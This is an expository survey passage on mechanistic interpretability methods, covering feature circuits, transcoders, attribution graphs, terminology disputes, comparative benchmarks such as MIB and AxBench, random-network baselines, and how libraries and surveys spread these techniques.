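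On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas a neuron circuit needed about 1,500 to account for half. Marks and colleagues caution that the comparison is unfair to neurons, because each error node can carry a whole vector of unexplained information. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The circuit they interpreted in detail had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it accounted for about a fifth of the model's performance. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) disputes the need for learned features.

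Marks and colleagues' best evidence came from a classifier they trained to tell professors from nurses. The training biographies included only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier got the profession right 61.9% of the time, and its answers matched gender 87.4% of the time. Marks and colleagues inspected the 67 features in its circuit and switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to the task. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and the match with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. After some retraining on the original biographies, accuracy reached 93.1%, about the same as for a classifier trained on balanced data. They abandoned a version of the method that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. This is the type of debugging test Räuker and colleagues had wanted, although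 Marks and colleagues already knew what the flaw was because they had introduced it themselves.

In these circuits, the links between features still passed through ordinary feed-forward layers. Suppose a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one input. Patching can show this, but not whether English surnames would activate the later feature too, or whether Polish surnames always do. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, addressed this by replacing the feed-forward layer itself. A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but training pushes it to predict the layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding a single activation:

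loss = ‖MLP(**x**) − TC(**x**)‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …)

Here TC(**x**) is the transcoder's output and *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on are its feature strengths. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction, which it writes to the residual stream. The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same token is

strength of the earlier feature × (its decoder direction · the later feature's encoder direction)

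If the earlier feature's decoder direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the later feature's encoder direction is (0.5, 0.25), their dot product is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The earlier feature contributes 2 to the later one when its strength is 4, and nothing when it is inactive. Its strength changes with the input, but the dot product is fixed once the transcoders are trained, so researchers can treat it as a connection between the two features that doesn't depend on the input.

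The same calculation can show which tokens most directly activate a feature. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggested Polish surnames before anyone had looked at example sentences. In a blind comparison of 50 random features of each kind, Dunefsky and colleagues found 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features interpretable. The difference is too small to favour either method, but the result suggests that transcoders gain their clearer connections without losing much interpretability.

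### An attribution graph, step by step

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a report from Anthropic, extended this into a method for tracing the computation behind a single answer. They cite Sharkey and colleagues' account of reverse engineering and add a step, after description, for working out how the components interact. One of their examples is an 18-layer model's completion of "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG":

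1. *Train the replacement.* They train a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest for this model has 10 million features. When it replaces the feed-forward layers, the most likely next token matches the original model's on about half of the test prompts.
2. *Correct it for this prompt.* They add back the transcoder's errors and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation at their values in the original run. The outputs now match exactly, and each feature's input is a simple sum of contributions.
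3. *Calculate the edges.* The nodes are the active features, the tokens, the errors and the possible outputs. Each edge is the source's strength times its connection to the target, as in the transcoder example, but with paths through the frozen attention heads included.
4. *Prune the graph.* Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by 20%.
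5. *Label and group the features.* A person looks at what each feature responds to and promotes. For instance, three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts, but here all that matters is that the word starts with D, so Ameisen and colleagues treat them as one group.
6. *Test the result in the original model.* They reverse the sign of a group's activations and check whether the groups that depend on it respond as the graph predicts.

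The finished graph has three main paths, which start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word activates features that promote its first letter in the right position, and these feed into features for saying "DA" and then "DAG". Other features indicate that the model is writing an acronym that already has its N. In the tests, suppressing a word weakened the features for its first letter, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "DA" features.

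These tests support the outline of the explanation more than its details. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once, kept attention fixed, and chose the range of layers that produced the largest effect. In a broader check, the graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another correlated at 0.72 with the measured effects of ablation. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change, but errors built up over later layers.

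### What the graphs miss

Freezing attention removes part of what many circuit papers set out to explain. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt", induction heads find the earlier "Aunt" and copy the next word. The attribution graph shows only that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. Ameisen and colleagues admit that earlier methods could explain how the heads find the word, and that their own method might count as a step backwards in this respect. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

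Errors are another problem. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so they couldn't trace why the model refused. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even though a model may give an answer because something has suppressed the feature for saying "I don't know". Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with "during" and found no feature active on all of them.

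A replacement model can match the original's outputs but compute them differently. For a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model builds up the signal layer by layer, the graph misrepresents how the model works.

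Researchers outside Anthropic soon tried the method on other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free software library for producing the graphs, with an interface on the website Neuronpedia. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, report that replications reproduced many of the original findings. For example, Gemma-2-2B completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" partly by activating Texas features and then Austin features, though it also uses shortcuts directly from Dallas to Austin.

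They also found that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Other researchers had evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, but the graphs show features for particular combinations of digits, like entries in a lookup table. Each graph records one computation, such as 57 + 39, and doesn't directly reveal a general method for adding *x* and *y*. A single attribution graph is therefore only part of an explanation under Sharkey and colleagues' definition of mechanistic work, which is about generalisation.

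### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that researchers use "mechanistic" inconsistently. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, had distinguished four uses of the word. Two describe the research, and two describe the community it comes from:

| Use | What counts | Techniques it admits |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Finding causal mechanisms inside the network | Patching, ablation and alignment search, but not a probe or autoencoder without a causal test |
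| Broad technical | Any study of a model's internals | Also probing, logit lens, autoencoders and attention maps, but not tests of inputs and outputs alone |
| Narrow cultural | Work by the mechanistic interpretability community | Any technique, if the researchers belong to that community |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models | All of the above, and input attribution |

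Barez and colleagues insist on causal evidence, which is close to the narrow technical use of "mechanistic". Sharkey and colleagues are closer to the broad technical use because they accept probes, though they want causal tests before anyone relies on them. Some researchers are even stricter and require a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this requirement would exclude most early mechanistic work, including the original account of induction heads, which explained only one part of the path.

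The cultural uses of "mechanistic" explain otherwise puzzling classifications. In a 2022 guide, Nanda classified activation patching as mechanistic, but not ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues developed alongside causal tracing. He described the field as having its own culture and "research taste" and avoided a strict technical definition.

Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" for work on image models, to distinguish the study of circuits from the saliency maps that dominated interpretability in computer vision. The distinction was useful there, but when researchers began applying the term to language models in 2021, others were already studying neurons, attention heads and representations in those models. This older community had held a workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018. The newer community drew many people from AI safety, who mostly shared results on blogs, forums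 and chat servers until mid-2023.

### Did the newer community rediscover old methods?

Several language-processing researchers publicly criticized mechanistic interpretability work for overlooking or reinventing earlier research. Yonatan Belinkov complained in 2023 that a paper on controlling models through their representations had failed to engage with about five years of earlier work, and Jacob Andreas joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". The evidence for this criticism is strong for individual techniques. Nanda's guide credited activation patching to Meng and colleagues' 2022 paper, although Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had both used it on neural networks in 2020. Steering by adding vectors has roots in work on word embeddings from 2013, and language researchers had studied sparse encodings since at least 2018. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability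 often began their history in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers could easily miss the earlier work.

The newer community gave earlier researchers too little credit, and Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that it was also repeating old debates, such as whether a correlation shows that a model uses information. Language researchers had developed control tasks and erasure experiments for probes before others had to argue for causal tests of autoencoder features.

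The newer community also made contributions of its own, beyond renaming existing methods. Earlier work had described individual attention heads with predictable behaviour, while the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads interact. Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newer researchers with more frequent causal checks on attention patterns and a particular interest in resolving polysemantic neurons. The lack of contact was mutual, since many language researchers didn't know the newer community existed. Some of the newer researchers later credited the earlier work. Heimersheim and Nanda's 2024 guide, for example, cites the early patching papers.

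Saphra and Wiegreffe had published in the older tradition, and their evidence for the dispute is mostly social media posts and selected precedents rather than a systematic comparison of papers. The precedents for patching and probing are still clear. The case is weaker for circuits and for dictionary learning on large models, where the newer researchers built substantially on older ideas.

By 2024, many language researchers had adopted the "mechanistic" label themselves. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this partly to funding and student interest, and credit the newer community with making the whole field more popular. Some researchers had changed only what they called their work, so the growing number of papers described as mechanistic is poor evidence that methods had changed.

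## How the standard techniques fared in comparative tests

Before 2025, it was hard to find out which methods worked best. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three large machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classified 77% of the papers as proposing a new method and 56% as claiming to test whether explanations were faithful to the model. These figures are approximate, since the language model agreed with a manual check on 88% of 25 sampled answers. Researchers often devised their own measure of faithfulness, so readers couldn't easily compare results across papers. Räuker and colleagues had asked for shared benchmarks in 2022, and several teams produced them in 2025.

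### Finding circuits

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared how well methods find the circuit for a task and how well they find where a model stores a particular variable. The circuit tests used GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Two of the four tasks, indirect objects and arithmetic, were already familiar. The team chose the other two, simple multiple-choice questions about colours and school science questions, because hardly anyone had studied them. Part of the test data is private, which makes it harder to tune a method to the answers.

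Each method scores the model's edges or nodes by importance. The team then builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from a counterfactual prompt. The faithfulness of a circuit is

*f* = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

where each term is a logit difference. This has the same form as the normalised patching score.

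The mediator survey noted that people use "faithfulness" in two ways, and MIB has a metric for each. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of *f* against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better. If *f* were 1.2 at every size, CPR would be 1.2 and CMD would be 0.2. A circuit can score above 1 by leaving out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. This improves its CPR but worsens its CMD.

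Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to use a known circuit for the indirect-object task. Here a method's score is the chance that it ranks a true edge above a false one, so guessing gives about 0.5. The other columns show CMD:

| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
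| Attribution patching of edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| The same, averaging gradients over several inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Attribution patching with averaged gradients did best overall. Exact patching was best on GPT-2 small but, surprisingly, did much worse on Qwen than the gradient methods meant to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest this could be because exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. Exact patching also tests edges one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing thousands together. That can't be the whole explanation, because the learned mask considers many edges at once and wasn't the top method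 either.

Methods that scored nodes did badly throughout, partly because including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges.

Information flow routes is the only method in the table that uses no intervention, real or estimated. It keeps an edge if the output of one component closely resembles the input of the next. On CMD, it beat random scores in 8 of the 11 combinations of model and task and lost in the other 3, while attribution patching of edges beat them in all 11. But on the known circuit, it tied with the best overall method. One reason for the difference may be that CMD is itself a patching test, which is appropriate for causal claims but favours methods that search for circuits by patching or by estimating its effects.

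CMD is also a lenient test of small circuits. Circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges, the ones a person might try to read, cover only a tenth of the range of sizes. If a method's circuits had an *f* of 0 below that size and matched the model perfectly above it, its CMD would be only about 0.1.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on an open contest that used MIB. Three teams entered eight circuit methods, and the strongest entries refined existing methods. One team averaged the scores from three kinds of attribution patching and a learned mask. Another recalculated the scores on resampled data and dropped edges whose effect changed sign. The second approach gave some of the best CMD scores, where lower is better, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama it did worse than plain attribution patching (0.45 compared with 0.09). Arad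 and colleagues concluded that no method was clearly best.

The averaging method reached a CPR of 2.43 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, meaning that its circuits, on average, beat the empty circuit by more than twice the full model's margin. The circuits were good collections of helpful components but did not accurately describe what the model does.

### Finding a variable chosen in advance

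MIB's other track starts with a hypothesis about a variable the model computes. For example, a model that adds two-digit numbers might keep track of whether to carry a one. To test a proposed location for this variable, the researcher runs "17 + 25" but replaces the features at that location with their values from "30 + 47", which needs no carry. If those features hold the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

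The methods differ in the units they swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new directions from the hypothesis. For neurons, principal components and sparse autoencoder features, Mueller and colleagues took the units as given and used the hypothesis only to train a mask that selects among them. The simplest baseline swaps the whole activation. These are average scores across layers, in per cent:

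| Units swapped | Position of the right answer, Gemma-2 | Country of a city, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 77 | 57 | 54 |
| Selected neurons | 63 | 53 | 47 |
| Selected principal components | 52 | 47 | 37 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 51 | 49 | 38 |
| Whole activation | 44 | 49 | 35 |

DAS, which Atticus Geiger helped develop, usually came first, as one would expect of the only method that builds its units to fit the hypothesis. The comparison between the other methods is more informative. Given the same supervision, neurons generally did better than autoencoder features. At the best layer for the answer-position variable, swapping autoencoder features scored 65%, while swapping the whole activation scored 77%. So autoencoders, which were supposed to separate concepts, gave researchers no better units than the ones the network already had.

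The results for carrying are hard to interpret because a low score could mean either that the method is poor or that the hypothesis is wrong. In Gemma-2, every method performed at about chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have a carry variable, or may represent it non-linearly.

In the contest, one team extended DAS with non-linear functions. On Llama-3.1, the simpler version of this extension raised the average score for a city's country from 58% to 70% and for its continent from 75% to 84%, but it didn't help with the carry. Arad and colleagues warn that flexible methods like this may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model. Hewitt and Liang raised the same problem about large probes in 2019.

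### Detecting and steering concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well techniques could recognise a concept in text and make a model write about it, which is closer to what an engineer might want. The tests used two layers from each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For each layer, 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, came from the published labels of sparse autoencoder features. A language model then wrote responses that included each concept.

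The supervised methods had 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. One of the simplest, difference-in-means, averages the activations for each half and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction. Researchers detect the concept by measuring how far a new activation points along that direction, and steer by adding a multiple of the direction to the model's activations. The test set for detection included difficult negatives, in which a related word appeared in another sense.

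For steering, a language model gave each response three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero overall. A method therefore can't score well by making the model only repeat a concept such as "Golden Gate Bridge".

In tests by Wu and colleagues, prompting was the best way to steer a model, followed by fine-tuning. Among methods that change activations, only one came close, and the team had developed it themselves. Difference-in-means was among the best at detecting concepts. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive at either task, even though the tested concepts came from the labels of the autoencoders' own features.

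Using those labels may have hurt the autoencoders' scores. If a language model has mislabelled a feature, steering with it will produce the wrong concept, and AxBench counts this as a failure. The supervised methods learn from examples written to match the label, so they can succeed even if the label doesn't fit the autoencoder's feature. An engineer who relied on the published labels would run into the same problem, so the low scores are a fair measure of the whole procedure, but they are weaker evidence about the directions an autoencoder contains.

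Later work supports this distinction. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) reported steering results two to three times better after filtering out features with little effect on the output. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels with human ones. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions, and looked for features active mainly in posts with a particular tag, such as "baseball", which then became the feature's label. They kept the 50 best matches that also passed a test of influence on the output, and chose a steering strength for each feature separately.

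With these features, autoencoders came close to the AxBench score of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but still did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen call the result a partial rebuttal, which seems about right, because they chose concepts for which a well-matched feature existed, whereas AxBench scored LoRA on concepts fixed in advance. Their result shows that some autoencoder features steer well, but an engineer with a particular concept in mind may not find a feature that works for it.

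They also question whether prompting is a fair baseline, since developers train chat models to follow instructions. Prompting is a fair baseline for controlling a model, and a more complicated method should have to beat it. It is less relevant when researchers want to find out what a direction represents, because a successful prompt reveals nothing about the model's internals.

### Do autoencoder features make better probes?

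Detection should be easier for sparse autoencoders than steering. If their features correspond to concepts, a probe that uses a few features should need less data than one trained on raw activations and be less likely to rely on irrelevant patterns. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification datasets, mainly with Gemma-2 9B. To make the task difficult, they used few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data.

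Autoencoder probes won on some datasets, but with this many datasets, a method can win a few by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether adding autoencoder probes to a researcher's toolkit would help. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data, first from a set of ordinary probes and then from a set that also included autoencoder probes. The larger set gave no consistent improvement. The team also found that simple baselines could spot bad labels and misleading correlations about as well as autoencoders.

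Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result when it trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025, *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*). Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of request missing from their training data. Probes on a few autoencoder features could fit the training data but did clearly worse on the new kinds. Training the autoencoders on chat data narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

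The team announced in March 2025 that it would make fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority. The decision was notable because the team had built Gemma Scope, the autoencoders that MIB and AxBench used for Gemma. The team still considered autoencoders a reasonable tool for exploring a model and suggesting hypotheses.

Better autoencoders might do better, but progress is hard to measure. SAEBench, by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), compares over 200 of them on tests that include separating related concepts and removing knowledge from a model. In their tests, better scores on the usual measures, such as accuracy in rebuilding activations, didn't reliably lead to better practical performance. One design that was slightly worse on the usual measures was much better at separating concepts. As Mueller and colleagues point out, SAEBench covers only autoencoders, so it can't show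 whether to use an autoencoder rather than another method.

The strongest reply to the negative results, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), accepts most of them. It argues that probes and steering vectors naturally outperform sparse autoencoders when a researcher can name the concept and collect examples of it, but that autoencoders are useful when nobody knows what to look for. MIB, AxBench and both probing studies specified the concept beforehand, so they didn't test this use.

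Some of the same researchers had tested it in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025). They looked for properties of a text that predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. On real datasets, their method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as the baselines and used far less computing power. Some of the baselines used language models to propose hypotheses. This is good evidence that autoencoders can find unexpected patterns in a collection of texts. It is less direct evidence that they can find unexpected mechanisms in a model, because the method applied autoencoders to text embeddings to study the texts rather than the model that produced the embeddings.

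### Dead salmons

All these benchmarks compare methods with one another or with simple baselines. A method could win such a comparison and still produce convincing explanations of a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of statistical tests they ran.

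The interpretability version is to run a method on a network with random weights. The paper collects earlier reports of plausible results from such networks for saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and causal abstraction. It then turns the comparison into a statistical test. The researcher scores the method on the trained network and on many randomised copies, and calculates

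*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04.

The paper's experiments apply this test to probes, using 100 randomised networks each time. In the first experiment, probes on BERT predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks. At the usual 5% threshold, this means at each layer at least five of the 100 random networks did as well. In the second, probes predicted parts of speech, and only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random networks.

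The third experiment revisited the claim that language models contain a map of the world. Probes on Pythia-160M predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while passing them through the trained layers raised it slightly, leaving the trained model clearly ahead of the random one. The trained layers therefore add some geographical structure, but much of what the probes find is already in the word embeddings.

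The trained layers of BERT may still contain information about sentiment or grammar, but the results from random networks show how little of the probe's success comes from processing that the model learned. Random layers preserve a lot of the information in the words, and a probe can recover it. A careful study needs both Hewitt and Liang's control task, which randomises the labels to detect a probe that memorises, and a randomised network, which detects a probe that reads off what was already in the input.

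### Explanations as approximate models

Comparing a method with random networks doesn't help when several different explanations fit the trained one. The paper therefore proposes to treat every explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model that predicts the answers to questions about the network. A researcher has to declare three things: which questions matter and how often, what kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure an error. An explanation's score is its average error over the questions:

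*L*(explanation) = average of *D*(the network's answer, the explanation's answer)

where *D* is the chosen measure of error. For a probe, the questions are about labels and the allowed explanations are linear classifiers. For a circuit, they concern what the network does when a researcher ablates everything else. Interchange intervention accuracy is simply 1 − *L*, if the questions are swaps and each wrong prediction counts as 1.

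A small example shows why the choice of questions matters. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A researcher tests a possible circuit by setting all nodes outside it to 0 and checking the output. Circuits with only A, only B, or both all work perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a choice between A and B, which are interchangeable.

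Another test sets A to 1 while the input is 0. The network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Doing the same with B rules out the circuit with only A, so only the full circuit predicts every result correctly. This is the either/or case that makes patching in one direction misleading. An extra intervention resolves it here, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

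The surveys classify methods by type, such as observational or interventional, or by target, such as neurons or layers. The surrogate framework evaluates an explanation by what it predicts and how often it is wrong, so researchers can compare a probe and a circuit if they can state a set of questions that both answer. Observational and interventional methods still differ in what usually goes wrong. With probes and autoencoders, many predictive patterns fit the same data, and the remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation. Causal methods have a different problem, which is that a network may have several mechanisms that are each sufficient, so researchers need to ask more varied questions.

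The framework is still mostly a proposal, since the paper's experiments test only probes and don't rank the standard techniques by error. Researchers can also choose questions that suit a favourite method, as the paper acknowledges, but readers would be able to see the choice. The paper argues against relying on usefulness alone, as supporters of practical benchmarks may prefer, because a spurious result (a "dead salmon") can still score well on a benchmark without a random comparison or an estimate of uncertainty. This problem is more serious for flexible searches such as non-linear DAS than for AxBench's steering test, where the model either writes about the concept or doesn't.

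### Which distinctions predicted performance

When researchers knew what they wanted to find, supervision was the best predictor of how well a method performed. It explains the success of DAS, difference-in-means and ordinary probes. Jørgensen and Hansen also improved autoencoders by adding supervision at the labelling stage. Most taxonomies treat supervision as secondary. Bereska and Gavves don't include it among their four axes, and Mueller's 2024 survey sorts methods first by mediator, then uses supervision to describe how researchers search for one.

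Training a probe on labels doesn't guarantee success, however. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a contest to predict whether a model that solves an olympiad mathematics problem would still solve an altered version. In the first trials, on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, a supervised probe was right up to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier based on signals of the model's confidence during reasoning reached 69%. The samples were small and the margins of error overlap, but the probe scored far below the near-perfect results of DeepMind's probes on harmful requests.

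Whether a method was causal or correlational mattered less than the 2024 surveys might suggest. Difference-in-means is correlational and was excellent at detection, where the task is only to recognise a concept. Information flow routes was mostly poor at finding circuits, where the test was causal. But on Qwen, attribution patching, which gave good estimates from many examples, beat exact measurement from fewer. A stricter version of the distinction would have predicted the opposite, because it classes attribution patching as non-causal on the grounds that it only estimates interventions.

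The type of unit a method used was also a poor predictor of its performance. DAS and sparse autoencoders both use directions in activation space, but in MIB DAS was usually at the top and sparse autoencoders near the bottom, with neurons in between. For circuits, the choice between edges and nodes did make a large difference, though the way MIB measures circuit size exaggerates it. None of these comparisons included a language model designed to be easier to interpret, so they didn't test the oldest distinction, between intrinsic and post hoc methods.

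## Did the surveys shape which techniques became standard?

By the time the comparative tests of 2025 appeared, most of the techniques they covered were already standard. Researchers had adopted activation patching, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens without knowing how well they worked compared with the alternatives. Surveys may have steered researchers toward these techniques, since newcomers who read that a field has a handful of basic methods will probably learn those. Alternatively, surveys may only have described a choice that AI companies, software developers and the suppliers of open models had already made.

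### What would separate the two explanations

If surveys shaped which techniques became standard, we would expect techniques to spread after a survey made them prominent, software and courses to use the survey's categories or cite it as a reason for what they include, and researchers to act on its advice. If surveys only recorded what researchers had already chosen, we would expect a category to appear after the technique had spread, and advice that went against laboratories' current practice to have little effect.

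A survey can't have launched a technique that was already in use, but it could still have helped make it standard. A technique may be popular among specialists for a while and become standard only when surveys present it to everyone else. One way to test for this would be to compare the later use of techniques that were about equally popular before a survey came out, some of which it featured and some of which it left out. Asking researchers where they learned the methods they use would be more direct.

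Overlapping authorship makes the two explanations harder to separate. Neel Nanda wrote an introductory guide in 2022, created a widely used software library, and co-wrote the practical guide to activation patching and the 2025 open-problems paper. Atticus Geiger helped develop distributed alignment search and co-wrote the open-problems paper and the MIB benchmark paper. If a technique appears in a research paper, a library and a survey because the same person favours it, the survey may have added little to its spread.

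### The order of events

For patching and autoencoders, the order is fairly clear:

| | Activation patching | Sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Early work | Two teams used it on neural networks in 2020 | Language researchers studied sparse encodings by 2018 |
| Spread | 15 of the 24 papers in Heimersheim and Nanda's list date from 2023 | Two papers on language models in autumn 2023, then Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024 |
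| Place in the 2022 survey | One sentence, under dataset-based methods | No heading |
| Place in Bereska and Gavves's survey (April 2024) | A row in the table of methods | A row in the table of methods |
| Ready-made resources | Libraries including TransformerLens and pyvene | Gemma Scope (August 2024) and Llama Scope (October 2024) |

The 2022 survey probably did not cause either trend. It included the early patching studies, but nothing in its structure suggested that they would soon become central. Patching had also spread before Bereska and Gavves gave it its own row.

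The timing is closer for autoencoders, because the April 2024 survey appeared only seven months after the first of the 2023 papers. But Anthropic reported its results on Claude 3 Sonnet the following month, too soon for the survey to have prompted such a large project. The survey may still have influenced smaller teams later.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists eleven milestones from 2020 to 2023. They include the introduction of circuits, the use of causal mediation analysis on GPT-2, path patching, ACDC and dictionary learning for circuits, but no surveys. This is only weak evidence that surveys did not shape which techniques became standard, because people who compile milestones tend to look for new methods and results.

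Transcoders are a later case. Neither of the 2024 surveys gave them their own category, though one came out before transcoders did. Anthropic still based its circuit tracing on them and released free software for it, and researchers elsewhere soon took it up. A laboratory's example and a usable tool were apparently enough for the technique to spread without the surveys' help.

### Software and trained models

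TransformerLens, the library Nanda created, is the "de facto standard" for mechanistic research on GPT-style models, according to *transformer-lens-interpretability*, a skills.sh page of instructions for AI agents. The page is promotional, so its ranking deserves some caution, but its description of the library is more useful. TransformerLens puts a hook on every activation, and through these hooks the researcher's code can read or replace values while the model runs. The recommended uses include activation patching, saving activations for later study, examining attention patterns, analysing circuits, and splitting a token's final score into the contributions of individual components.

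A library like this makes some kinds of research much easier than others. Once the hooks are in place, a researcher can patch, ablate or steer with small changes to the same code. Hooks help much less with continual learning, adversarial training or modular design, all of which had headings in the 2022 survey, because these methods change how engineers train the model. Researchers with such a library may well have moved towards post hoc methods for this reason, whatever a survey recommended.

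Another library, pyvene, is a framework for interventions on models written in PyTorch, a common toolkit for neural networks. A similar page for AI agents, agentskill.sh's *ai-research-04-mechanistic-interpretability-pyvene*, refers them to the library's own 2024 paper and tutorials. Both pages are minor sources, but they show developers using software to pass methods on to new users, in this case AI agents.

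For sparse autoencoders, the trained models probably matter more than the code. Training them takes a lot of compute and usually has to be repeated for each layer, so small teams often use ones that others have published. Google DeepMind's release of Gemma Scope therefore influenced which models and layers other people studied, in a way that a survey doesn't.

The causation could also run the other way, since developers write libraries for methods that people already want to use. To find out, someone could compare the release dates and downloads of libraries such as SAELens, which is for sparse autoencoders, and nnsight, which gives access to model internals, with the yearly number of papers that use a given technique. For courses such as ARENA, which trains people for technical work in AI safety, someone could check whether the syllabus follows a survey's categories, a library's functions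 or a set of well-known papers. Without such comparisons, the argument that software shaped which techniques became standard rests more on a plausible mechanism than on dates.

### What citations can show

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) measured how interpretability and analysis research affects natural language processing as a whole. They built a citation graph of 185,384 papers, which included every paper published from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the field's two leading conferences, along with the papers that these cite and the papers that cite them. A classifier assigned topics to the papers from outside the two conferences. They also surveyed 138 researchers and practitioners, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

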